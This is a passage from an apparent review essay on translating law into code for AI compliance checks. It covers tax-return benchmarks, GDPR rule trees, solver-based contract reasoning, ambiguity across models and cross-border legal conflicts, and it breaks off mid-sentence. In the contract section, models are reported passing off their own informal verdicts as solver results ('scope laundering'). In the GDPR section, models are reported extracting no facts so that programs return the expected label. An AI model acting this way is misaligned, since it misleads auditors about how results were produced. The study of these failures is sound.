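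The system then runs the program on worked returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, with at most two returns per form. These returns give an expected value for every cell, so the system can find the functions whose results don't match and have the model rewrite only those, for up to 20 rounds. Han and colleagues then froze the code and tested it on returns not used for repairs, taken from *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that human experts built for testing commercial tax software. A return counts as correct only if every evaluated line matches exactly.

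This table gives the share of correct returns for tax year 2025. "Self-debugging" means the model revises the whole program based on the results of running it, without the system pointing to particular cells.

| Model | Computes the return itself | Same, with web search | Writes code in one pass | Self-debugging | Law and Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
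| GPT-5.5 (Medium) | – | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Han and colleagues say the test set has 51 returns, but these percentages don't fit that number. The figures in the first two columns are all multiples of 2%, which implies 50 returns, and those in the other three are multiples of 2.5%, which implies 40. Only their separate results for tax year 2024 fit 51. The abstract compares 66% for the best language model with 100% on 51 returns, so it seems to mix figures from two tax years. The main finding holds even if ten returns are missing from the code columns and GPT-6's program would have failed all ten, because it would still have got 40 of 50 right, or 80%.

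Most of GPT-6's gain came from writing a program rather than from repairing it. Its first draft scored 95%, leaving only two of 40 returns to fix, and its first draft for tax year 2024 got all 51 returns right. When GPT-6 computed the 2025 returns itself, it got 83% of cells right but only 38% of returns, because one wrong cell makes the whole return wrong and often causes errors in later cells. Many of these errors were small. Allowing an error of up to $5 per line raises the 38% to 54% but barely changes the scores for code.

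Research by Columbia University's DAPLab suggests that strong models' mistakes also cluster in a few places. When Claude Opus 5.5 prepared tax returns, its error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average.

The targeted repair that gives *Law and Order* its name had mixed results. It raised GPT-5.5 from 17.5% to 95%, while self-debugging reached only 37.5%. But both Claude models and Kimi K3 did better with self-debugging, and GPT-6 and Gemini did equally well with either method. Han and colleagues suggest that developers have already trained the Claude models to debug whole programs. The ranking changed again on the 2024 returns, where self-debugging lowered GPT-6 from a perfect first draft to 86% and Opus from 92% to 76%. GPT-5.5 reached 73% with self-debugging but only 35% with targeted repair, mainly because it never correctly encoded the line that computes the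 refund. On this evidence, neither repair method is a safe default, and a developer would need fresh test returns to know which version to keep.

A perfect score on test returns also doesn't prove that the whole program is right, because the 2025 test returns exercised about 73% of the program's branches (the alternative paths it can take depending on the facts) and the repair returns exercised 44%. Han and colleagues sampled 50 cells and had an AI coding agent compare Opus's code with trusted reference code. The agent proved the two versions equivalent for 43 cells. For each of the other seven, it found an input on which they gave different results. Opus was wrong in six of these. In the seventh, the reference code wrongly gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions allow $200,000.

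### Why tax forms suit the method

Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that tax software has long been successful because its inputs and outputs are mostly numbers, its reasoning is mostly arithmetic, and each figure can be traced to a document. When tax software produces an illegal result, it is usually because someone put a real event in the wrong accounting category before the calculation started.

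Forms have two further advantages over statutes. Unlike a statute on chatbots, a worked tax return gives an expected value at nearly every step, so a programmer can trace a wrong total to a particular cell. The tax authority has also already done much of the interpreting, in instructions that it writes for ordinary taxpayers and updates each year in one place, whereas a lawyer working from the statute has to gather amendments and cross-references. The programs therefore follow the instructions, which have less legal authority than the statute. If the instructions misstated the law, the code would repeat the mistake and still pass its tests.

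Few provisions about what a chatbot may tell its users look like this. California's three-hour reminder comes close, but its reasonable-person clause does not.

### Where the GDPR trees went wrong

Nguyen and colleagues tested formalization on law that involves less arithmetic. One language model invented a scenario, wrote the rule tree and listed the facts. Four others scored each sample for realism, format, logic and legal accuracy. Samples that averaged at least 70 out of 100 went on to human review, so a sample could score 10 for legal accuracy and still qualify by scoring 90 on the other three criteria.

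About 400 samples passed. Six annotators chose 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad cases, and a legal expert reviewed their decisions. Each annotator worked on different samples, so the study has no measure of how well they agreed. Because they set aside the ambiguous samples, the results cover fairly easy cases and show which kinds of error occur, but not how often.

The trees worked best where a short list of explicit facts triggers a right or duty, as in Article 20. They failed on several other kinds of provision, including narrow exceptions. In one scenario, a manufacturer called SteelForm hires an occupational health provider to examine its machine operators. An exception in Article 9 lets the provider process their medical data. SteelForm's personnel department then asks for anxiety scores and medication records. The model had encoded the whole examination program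 as one activity, so the provider's exception covered the employer too, and the tree classified the data transfer as lawful. Each step in the logic was valid, but the model had left out who was processing the data and why, and the exception depends on both.

Procedural duties caused the opposite error. A company may check someone's identity before it hands over their data, but the person has the right to the data whether or not the check is complete. One tree made a completed check a condition of the right itself, so a user still waiting for the check would have had no right to the data.

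The models also mishandled absolute rights, which can't be weighed against other interests. Under Article 21, for example, a company must stop direct marketing to a person who objects, whatever its commercial reasons. Nguyen and colleagues found that the generated trees tended to add such weighing anyway, which makes them too permissive.

Omissions are hard to encode because a program that lists only what a company did has no entry for a record the company failed to keep. In a related case, a company planned to pre-tick its advertising consent box and keep poorer records of consent. The question was whether the planned design would be lawful. The rule tree was adequate, but the model took its facts from the existing design, which was lawful. Nguyen and colleagues also found models exploiting the process by extracting no facts when the expected answer was "false", so that the program returned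 the right label with nothing to support it.

### Assumptions that contracts leave unsaid

People who read contracts fill gaps without noticing, and a solver can't. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured the difference on real confidentiality agreements. Each example in their data pairs a passage from an agreement, $P$, with a claim about it, $H$. Under strict logic, the passage entails the claim if

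$$P \land \lnot H$$

cannot be true, and contradicts it if $P \land H$ cannot be true. Everything else is neutral.

One passage allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The claim is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. A lawyer might well accept this, but strictly it doesn't follow, because the parties could have agreed on the purpose somewhere else. When Wang and colleagues relabeled an existing dataset by this standard, 109 labels changed:

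| Original label | Strict label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Neutral | 71 |
| Contradicted | Neutral | 18 |
| Neutral | Entailed | 14 |
| Neutral | Contradicted | 4 |
| Entailed | Contradicted | 1 |
| Contradicted | Entailed | 1 |

The paper reports 400 relabeled examples, but its totals for the three labels add up to 500, so the share of labels that changed is either 27% or 22%. Either way, about four in five changes were to neutral. People also had trouble applying strict logic. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels (Cohen's kappa 0.63) and disagreed mostly about whether a claim was entailed or neutral.

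Wang and colleagues then expanded the set to 610 examples and compared four ways of labeling them. In two, the model answered directly from the English text, with either a short or a detailed prompt. In the other two, the model first translated the text into logic, and then either the model or Z3, a widely used solver, determined what followed logically.

| Model | English, short prompt | English, detailed prompt | Logic, judged by the model | Logic, run by the solver |
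|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

A model that answered "neutral" every time would score 48%. Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. It clearly did for Claude, but the gains for Qwen and Llama were small, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better with the short English prompt. Newer models have since replaced all five, and Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024.

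The solver makes no logical mistakes, but it did worse than the models on labels defined by strict logic because some of the translations it received were faulty. Some lacked an assumption that the conclusion needed, and others contained invented ones. For a clause about returning materials, one model added permissions and continuing duties that aren't in the contract. Some of the code also didn't run. After three rounds of repair, 24% of DeepSeek's code and 29% of Llama's was still unusable, while Claude had no unusable code left.

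More worryingly, in the column where the models judged the logic themselves, every model sometimes reported that a claim was entailed or contradicted when the solver, given the same logic, returned neutral. This happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS and 52.5% with Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen if unusable code is left out. The prompt had asked for the answer that running the solver would give, but the models reasoned informally and presented their answer as the solver's, which Wang and colleagues call "scope laundering". An auditor who saw the logical formulas next to the verdict would assume that one had produced the other. Developers can avoid the problem by having ordinary code run the solver and record its output, even where the model's own guess is more often right.

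An output constraint also needs a policy for neutral results, where the solver can prove neither that a reply is lawful nor that it is a violation. Blocking only proven violations will let through many replies that a lawyer would object to, while blocking every reply not proven lawful will stop many harmless ones. Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle a case, so that a lawyer can accept or reject them.

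### Rules that depend on other rules

Models handle the connections between a regulation's provisions less well than the individual rules. For *Compliance-to-Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 307 programming tasks from Chinese rules for listed companies. Most tasks only require the model to fill in one or two missing lines. In the 58 tasks they class as difficult, the model has to write the entire program, which is much closer to real formalization. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, and counted a task as solved if the first attempt passed all its tests. The scores below are for prompts with one worked example.

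| Material given to the model | All tasks | Difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the regulation | 52.9% | 0.7% |
| Rules already structured by experts | 60.6% | 35.1% |
| Structured rules and reasoning steps | 78.1% | 59.4% |

Without a worked example, the model solved none of the difficult tasks, even when it had the experts' structure. The 78% score therefore applies to a model that starts after people have done much of the legal analysis. In the full pipeline, where a model also had to produce the structure, Li and colleagues traced about 45% of the failures to that earlier step. Another 30% came from complicated logic, such as nested exceptions and interacting thresholds. Larger and newer models would surely score higher, but part of the difficulty would remain, because errors in the structure carry over into the code.

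Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, worked on the complaints section of Australia's consumer code for telecoms companies. *Defeasible deontic logic* is a notation for rules that create duties and that other rules can override. It marks obligations with O, permissions with P and prohibitions with F. Two of the code's rules on closing a customer's complaint look roughly like this:

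$$r_1: \text{complaint} \Rightarrow [O]\,\lnot\text{close}$$

$$r_2: \text{complaint},\ \text{consent} \Rightarrow [P]\,\text{close}$$

If a customer has complained and hasn't consented, only $r_1$ applies, and the company must keep the complaint open. If the customer has consented, both rules apply and conflict. The logic resolves the conflict with a separate list of which rules override others. If the list puts $r_2$ above $r_1$, the company may close the complaint. To reach any conclusion, the program has to find a rule that supports it and show that each opposing rule either doesn't apply or is overridden. Horner and colleagues left the priority list out of their test because the passages offered few examples, so the models never had to encode priorities between rules.

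The models' output was compared with 52 rules written by experts. In the best overall result, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on similar passages matched 36 of the 52 in full and produced nine rules that matched none. OpenAI's o3 also matched 36 but produced 21 rules that matched none. In the main comparison, the models always labeled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly but had far more trouble with the conditions. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

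Some rules were correct individually but did not work together. The code also lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models wrote a condition such as "complied with clause 8.2.1(c)", but when they encoded that clause, they never wrote a rule that could make the condition true. The permission could therefore never apply, and a checker would have flagged companies for closing complaints lawfully. The models also gave the same fact different names in different passages, such as "resolve in 15 days" and "resolved by 15 days", which a program treats as unrelated facts unless someone connects them.

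The expert rules are an imperfect standard for judging models because experts also encode the same law differently. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in this logic. Only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. Some of the 16 rules that the best models missed may therefore reflect a different defensible reading rather than a mistake. Models also formalize the same provision differently.

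### Code that runs but encodes the wrong rule

In a trial published in August 2026, Wiles asked the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to express four English rules in formal logic within the Wolfram programming language. Three of the four translations ran without an error message but encoded the wrong rule, a fault that is harder to notice than a crash. Wiles used one model in one long session and judged the results himself, so the trial can't give an error rate. It is still useful because he printed the code along with the mistakes he had overlooked.

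Under one rule, everyone who wasn't wearing a tie, or who was blond, had to leave the room. The function GPT-4 wrote returned "true" for everyone, including Alice, who wore a tie and wasn't blond. Three of the four test cases should have returned "true" anyway, so the error was easy to miss.

Another rule required a secretary to note in an agenda whatever a manager was obliged to do. GPT-4 wrote a test for someone who wasn't a manager, with a comment that the secretary should then have no obligation. The code imposed one anyway because it never checked who the manager was. The last faulty translation was of a rule that a satellite must stay more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would have calculated a distance of zero for a satellite 400 kilometers directly above the station.

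Wiles had accepted all three as correct and found the errors only while preparing the paper, more than two years later. Current models write far better code, but they can still make this kind of mistake. One of the six faults that Han and colleagues found in Claude Opus 5.5's tax code came from a missing colon. The program looked for a spouse's date of birth under the label "SpouseDOB", but the input used "SpouseDOB:". It found no date and kept running, so a Virginia couple with a spouse born in 1956 lost an exemption for people aged 65 or over.

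More test cases help if some of them are cases where the rule should not apply. Tests containing only violations would never have exposed the function that ordered everyone out of the room. Comparing the program with an independently written version is a stronger check, because a proof of equivalence covers every possible input and a failed proof can produce a specific case where the two differ. Such a comparison revealed the missing colon, but it required reference code for the same tax forms, and nobody has written reference code for most statutes.

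## Choosing a reading where the law is ambiguous

Even without coding mistakes, two programs for the same statute can give different answers if the statute allows more than one reading. Courts can leave the question of which reading is correct open for years, until somebody brings a case that depends on it. A program has to give an answer the first time the question comes up, so its author must choose a reading, often before any judge has.

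### Kinds of ambiguity

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) separates words with several distinct meanings from words with one meaning but unclear boundaries. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" has a single meaning, but no exact height at which it starts to apply. Legal texts contain both kinds of word, along with difficulties that don't come from any one word.

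A *vague standard*, such as the "reasonable person" in SB 243, has no clear boundary. An *undefined term* may seem precise until an unusual case comes up. In 2024 an American appeals court considered whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" without defining it applied to a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline. A *gap* is a question that the text doesn't address, such as who may change SB 243's default three-hour reminder. *Unclear sentence structure* leaves readers unsure how the parts of a provision fit together, even when every word is plain.

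Vernie and Grabmair illustrate unclear structure with an invented provision. A company may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The provision then lists two conditions for deletion, that the retention period has expired and that the person has asked for erasure, with neither "and" nor "or" between them. With $b$ for the legal basis, $p$ for the expired period and $e$ for the erasure request, a programmer could write the right to keep the data in either of two ways:

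$$f_A = b \land \lnot(p \lor e) \qquad f_B = b \land \lnot(p \land e)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or". The two formulas give opposite answers exactly when

$$b \land (p \oplus e)$$

is true, where $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both". Suppose a hospital has a legal basis for keeping a patient's records, the retention period ended last month, and the patient hasn't asked for erasure. Under $f_A$ the hospital must delete the records, and under $f_B$ it may keep them. A more careful program could return "unresolved" and refer the case to a person, but like a solver's neutral results, such cases would need a policy of their own.

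### Nine models and ten provisions

Vernie and Grabmair tested how often models choose different readings by having nine models formalize ten provisions of EU law as trees of conditions. The provisions included parts of the GDPR, the AI Act and the rules on unfair contract terms. Claude Opus 4.6 then matched conditions that expressed the same legal concept in different trees. For every pair of trees, a solver went down to the deepest level at which the two trees still shared concepts and listed the minimal combinations of facts on which they gave opposite results. Finally, Claude turned a selection of these combinations into short scenarios that a lawyer could judge.

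The 90 trees made 360 pairs. Vernie and Grabmair set aside 56 pairs whose trees shared too little structure to give the solver much to compare. About half of the remaining 304 pairs were not equivalent, meaning that at least one combination of facts led the two trees to different results. A single pair had as many as 58,283 such combinations, although many were minor variants of each other.

Trees that shared more structure did not give noticeably closer results. The rank correlation between the amount of shared structure and the number of combinations on which two trees gave different results was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship. Of the quarter of pairs that shared the most structure, only 42% were equivalent. A reviewer therefore learns little about whether two encodings would decide cases the same way from how similar they look.

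The figure of one half shouldn't be generalized to all law, because Vernie and Grabmair deliberately picked provisions with nested conditions, and one unusual tree can make up to eight pairs differ. Each model also wrote only one tree per provision, so some differences between models might be no larger than those between two attempts by the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees differed from the other tree in 71% of pairs and Qwen 3.5's in 32%, but this doesn't rank the models by quality, since a tree that differs from the rest may include something they missed.

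### Race and police biometrics

In one of the stories, a company called SecureBio sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their facial geometry. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer their race. The clause exempts "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and, after an "or", "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". It is unclear whether "lawfully acquired" also limits what the police may do.

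Eight of the nine trees gave a result that depended on this question. The four by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 exempt any categorizing for law enforcement, so they allow SecureBio's system. The four by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 exempt it only if the data was lawfully acquired, so they ban the system. People disagree about the clause too. Vernie and Grabmair note that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading.

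The printed diagram of two of the trees shows how small the difference is in code. Let $l$ mean that a system labels or filters lawfully acquired data, and $c$ that it categorizes data for law enforcement. In simplified form, the exception is

$$l \lor c \ \text{ for Gemini} \qquad l \land c \ \text{ for Claude}$$

For SecureBio, $l$ is false and $c$ is true. Claude's version takes a defensible side in the legal debate but encodes it badly. Taken literally, it also denies the exception to an archive that filters lawfully acquired photographs for reasons unrelated to policing, which is hard to reconcile with the "or" in the text.

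### A disagreement that was only a mistake

In another story, Maria joins a gym. The manager makes up a clause on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500, gives her no chance to change it, and can't prove that they negotiated it. EU law can treat such a clause as unfair only if the parties did not individually negotiate it. Kimi's tree counts a clause as not individually negotiated only if the gym drafted it in advance and can't prove negotiation. Because the manager improvised this clause, the tree doesn't classify it as unfair. The trees by Claude and GLM require only one of the two conditions, so they classify the clause as unfair.

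Kimi's reading has no support in the directive. The rule on proof determines who has to produce evidence and doesn't add a condition the consumer must meet. A lawyer could settle this disagreement quickly, but the police question might need a court. The solver's output doesn't distinguish the two situations, because in both it only shows facts on which two formulas give different results.

GLM and Kimi also make the same error in the gym story. Both treat drafting in advance as part of the definition of a term that nobody negotiated, but the directive makes it only one case in which the law presumes a lack of negotiation. GLM's tree reached the right result because the manager happened to have no proof. Vernie and Grabmair's method reports only differences between trees, so they found the shared error by reading the trees themselves.

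Each model also saw only the text of one article, without the definitions, guidelines or case law that a lawyer would consult. Some of the four models that exempted all police use might have built different trees if they had seen Recital 30, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble. It describes the exception as covering datasets acquired in line with the law and mentions law enforcement as an example of where the exception can be useful.

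Agreement among models can also hide an ambiguity in a rule. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. On points the grading regulation didn't cover, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models gave scores in or near the majority's range. A company that polled those models would have concluded that the regulation was clear.

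### Verdicts that change with the wording of the question

If a rule stays in English, a checker has to interpret it anew for each answer, and the wording of the prompt may affect the interpretation. In *Prompting from the bench* (first released as *Not Ready for the Bench*), Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a driver has cover for "car accessories" and claims for a damaged GPS device. The researchers put each dispute to each model in nine wordings that should not change the answer. For example, one asked for "yes or no", another for "no or yes", and a third asked whether the model disagreed that the driver was covered.

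In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both verdicts at least once across nine wordings of the question. This figure overstates how inconsistent the models were in ordinary use, because some wordings were awkward enough to confuse people and one differing answer was enough to count. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict for at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, verdicts were unanimous in only 33% of combinations. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three small models each gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes.

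These models are old, and most had little training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test a judge's suggestion that such training is enough to reveal ordinary meaning. A 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5. Purushothama and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its verdicts still differed from people's.

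Among current models, the larger problem seems to be that different models settle on different readings. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave six models written rules for judging Korean customer-support conversations. In 36 cases, the customer only hinted at the situation that an exception covered, so the literal and intended readings of the rule led to different verdicts. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed it in 78% of verdicts when the rule was in Korean and 65% when it was in English, yet its verdicts were almost identical on repeated runs, with a kappa of 0.97. Testing only for consistency would not reveal that changing the model or translating the rule had changed how the rule was read.

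*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which defends using models to fill gaps in contracts, argues that a model's uncertainty is useful because people can measure it, and that the legally relevant statistic is how often the final verdict flips. A developer could put each clause to several models in several wordings and send a lawyer the clauses whose verdicts flip often. The Thai results suggest that this would catch many open questions but not all.

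### Recording a reading of the "reasonable person" clause

The research suggests having several models, or several lawyers, write out the possible readings of a provision, then listing the cases where those readings give different results. A solver can find these cases if the readings are in logic. The next steps are to ask a lawyer to decide the cases and to record each decision, the reasons for it and the source behind it.

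SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. It doesn't settle what that person has seen or whom the person resembles. At least three readings are possible:

- **Reply alone:** an ordinary adult sees only the latest reply.
- **Whole product:** an ordinary adult has seen the sign-up page and the entire conversation.
- **Intended user:** a typical member of the group that the product targets has seen the same things.

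Three invented cases separate them:

| Case | Reply alone | Whole product | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign-up page calls the product an AI. Weeks later the chatbot, playing a nurse, writes that it has just come home from a night shift. | Notice | No notice | No notice |
| The same product and reply, but the operator sells it to care homes for residents with memory loss. | Notice | No notice | Notice |
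| The sign-up page shows photographs of smiling "companions", and the latest reply is a bland remark about the weather. | No notice | Notice | Notice |

A lawyer can decide these cases much more easily than the abstract question of who the reasonable person is. An operator's record of the decision might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause and version | Section 22602(a), as in force on December 5, 2026 |
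| Question | Whose impression counts, and what has that person seen? |
| Readings considered | Reply alone, whole product, intended user |
| Decision | Intended user |
| Source | By analogy, the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, which judges a claim aimed at a particular group from that group's viewpoint |
| Owner | A named lawyer |
| Review | When a court or the attorney general interprets the clause, the legislature amends it, or the product finds a new audience |

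The operator could also avoid the choice by showing a clear notice in every conversation, which satisfies all three readings with little downside. An option that satisfies every reading is usually better than a clever interpretation, but it doesn't exist for rules where extra caution would withhold something users need, such as medical information. An auditor deciding whether last month's missing notice broke the law also still has to choose a reading.

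### Asking models what people would find reasonable

Under the whole-product and intended-user readings, an operator needs to know how people would react to its chatbot. It could survey them, but some researchers think a language model could stand in for the respondents. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to replicate three studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. The models reproduced patterns that one wouldn't predict from legal textbooks, such as people caring more about whether conduct is customary than about its costs and benefits. In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o imitate the 2,835 participants in a survey about the word "vehicle" and found no statistically significant difference between its answers and the real ones. But the survey dates from 2020, so its published results could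 have been in the model's training data.

Researchers also disagree about how close a match has to be. At its best cut-off, GPT-4 predicted the majority view in 83% of the insurance disputes that Purushothama and colleagues studied, while a program that always answered "covered" would have scored 61%. They consider an error in one case out of six disqualifying. Eric Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* reports similar figures for terms from real court cases but concludes that models predict ordinary readers' views about as well as judges do. Whether the models seem acceptable depends on whether they are compared with a perfect survey or with a judge using a dictionary. An operator that could afford a survey should compare the model with the survey.

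Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models and 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and the rest the ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they leaned toward governments and companies:

| Reasonable amount (median answer) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
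| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Length of a ban on working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering. California's landlord statute presumes that 24 hours is reasonable, so the models may have been recalling a rule rather than estimating what people think. When asked about the price of a demonstration permit, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while half of the people's answers were at least $75 from the human median.

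That lack of variety is a serious problem for the SB 243 clause. If 8% of users would mistake a chatbot for a human, a simulation in which every user reacts like the typical person would show nobody being misled. Patel and colleagues didn't test judgments about chatbots, so an operator would have to check any simulation against real users before relying on it.

### A number that someone must own

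Even with a perfect survey, someone has to choose a threshold, because SB 243 doesn't state how many people a chatbot must mislead before a reasonable person would be misled. That choice can determine whether the notice is required. If the survey finds that 8% of people are misled, the notice is required under a 5% threshold but not under a 10% threshold.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, presented a way of keeping such decisions visible at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They turned the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 43 checks that run automatically before and after a company releases a system. The Act uses phrases such as "appropriate levels" and "possible biases". Paul and Nandy replace the phrase about biases with eight measurements, which compare a system's outputs when only a person's demographic details change. For robustness,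 a system must score at least

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

where $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is an absolute minimum, $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is a reference score and $\delta$ is the drop that the company tolerates. With a floor of 0.85, a baseline of 0.93 and a tolerance of 0.05, the system needs 0.88. None of these numbers comes from the Act, so the checks store each one with its source.

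The choice of baseline deserves as much attention as the numbers. If a company resets the baseline to its latest release's score, a system that just passes at 0.88 lowers the next requirement to the floor of 0.85, even though nobody decided to relax the standard.

Paul and Nandy tested the checks on an advisory chatbot and a content generator. The checks reproduced all 12 findings of a manual expert audit in 18 hours of work instead of 72. This suggests the checks can find what auditors find, at least in these two systems, but it can't show that the thresholds are what the Act requires. Paul and Nandy want the recorded numbers to be open to challenge.

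Many companies already make choices like these. *歐美 AI 監管死線逼近* (July 2026), an article in the Taiwanese technology outlet TechNews, described AI developers as reluctant "quasi-legal interpreters" who turn vague and inconsistent laws into specific rules that a chatbot can follow.

### Who should settle the meaning

One objection is that developers should not choose a reading at all. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that when a model decides what a contested term means, power moves from publicly accountable interpreters to the companies that design and deploy the model. They cite an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", which a law had prohibited. A judge who interprets such a phrase gives reasons, and the losing side can appeal, but the district's pupils had no comparable way to question ChatGPT's answer.

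Legislators may also choose vague words on purpose, to leave room for judgment in individual cases. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared GPT with human judges on an accident case. The judges followed the law more often when it was a precise rule than when it was a vague standard. GPT followed both equally, and followed the law more often than the judges did overall. Someone who wants predictable decisions will prefer GPT's behavior, but if the legislature meant a standard to give judges some freedom, a checker that applies the standard like a rule removes that freedom.

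Compliance staff have always had to decide what vague laws mean. A bank employee who writes a call center script has to decide what counts as a clear warning, and customers rarely see the memo that explains why, if there is one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions settle ambiguities all the time, but the institutions they use for contrast follow recognizable procedures and have identifiable authors, which describes a court much better than a compliance department. A written reading with a named owner and a source is more open than most of what companies did before, provided that auditors and regulators can see it. Courts can still reject an operator's reading of SB 243 and award damages to the users it harmed.

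This reply is convincing for a single company that records its decisions, but it is weaker against the worry about scale, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues also raise. Compliance officers at different banks make different choices, which regulators and courts can compare. If most chatbot operators ask the same few models what "a reasonable person" means, they may all adopt the same reading, and anyone who questions it will have no competitor's practice to point to.

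## Handling laws that conflict across jurisdictions

A provision can conflict with another country's law even when everyone agrees on how to read it. Companies offer the same chatbot in many countries, so several legal systems may apply to a single reply.

### Two kinds of conflict

Let $x$ be an act, such as publishing a particular reply. With $O$, $P$ and $F$ again marking obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and a subscript for the country, two laws can conflict in these ways:

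$$\text{permit–forbid:}\quad F_A(x) \land P_B(x)$$

$$\text{require–forbid:}\quad O_A(x) \land F_B(x)$$

If one law permits an action and another forbids it, a company can obey both by not taking the action. It can't obey both if one law requires the action and the other forbids it.

Applying the strictest rule everywhere can resolve a permit–forbid conflict but not a require–forbid conflict. Let $L_A$ be the set of responses that are lawful in country $A$, counting silence as a response, and let $L_B$ be the same for country $B$. The strictest rule restricts the company to responses in both sets, $L_A \cap L_B$. This intersection contains at least silence in a permit–forbid conflict, but it is empty in a require–forbid conflict. Blocking the output, which engineers usually treat as the safe default, then violates the law of the country that requires it.

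*CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for finding contradictions in workplace policies, uses a similar test. Two clauses contradict each other if they cover the same situation and no single course of action satisfies both. Yet its test data also include, as contradictions, pairs in which one clause permits what the other prohibits, even though an employee could satisfy both by not taking the action. A company using such a tool would still have to identify the conflicts it can't avoid by choosing the more cautious option.

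### Holocaust denial in Germany and the United States

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code punishes people who publicly deny the Holocaust in a way likely to disturb the public peace, with up to five years in prison. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the same statement. Suppose that a company's AI system writes posts for a social network with users in both countries, and one draft denies the Holocaust:

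$$F_{\text{Germany}}(x) \land P_{\text{US}}(x)$$

The company can satisfy both laws by withholding the post everywhere, because the First Amendment restrains the government and doesn't oblige a private company to publish anything.

A filter that blocks every text containing Holocaust denial also blocks lawful uses, such as a speech an American novelist wants for a character who denies the Holocaust. The filter is stricter than the law of either country, because even German law makes exceptions for purposes such as art, research and teaching. It is also stricter if it blocks private replies, because the German offense requires a statement made in public or at a meeting.

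Many companies would accept withholding Holocaust denial worldwide, but a policy of applying the strictest rule everywhere also has to cover every other country's bans. Each additional country can only shrink the set of replies that are lawful everywhere. Thailand, for example, punishes insults to its king with up to 15 years in prison, so a service with this policy would have to withhold some criticism of the Thai monarchy from readers in Canada.

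### A US court order and Article 48 of the GDPR

Suppose that an American court orders a company to produce a French customer's chat records, and the company's AI system is about to send them. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. If no agreement covers the order, then on a strict reading of the article

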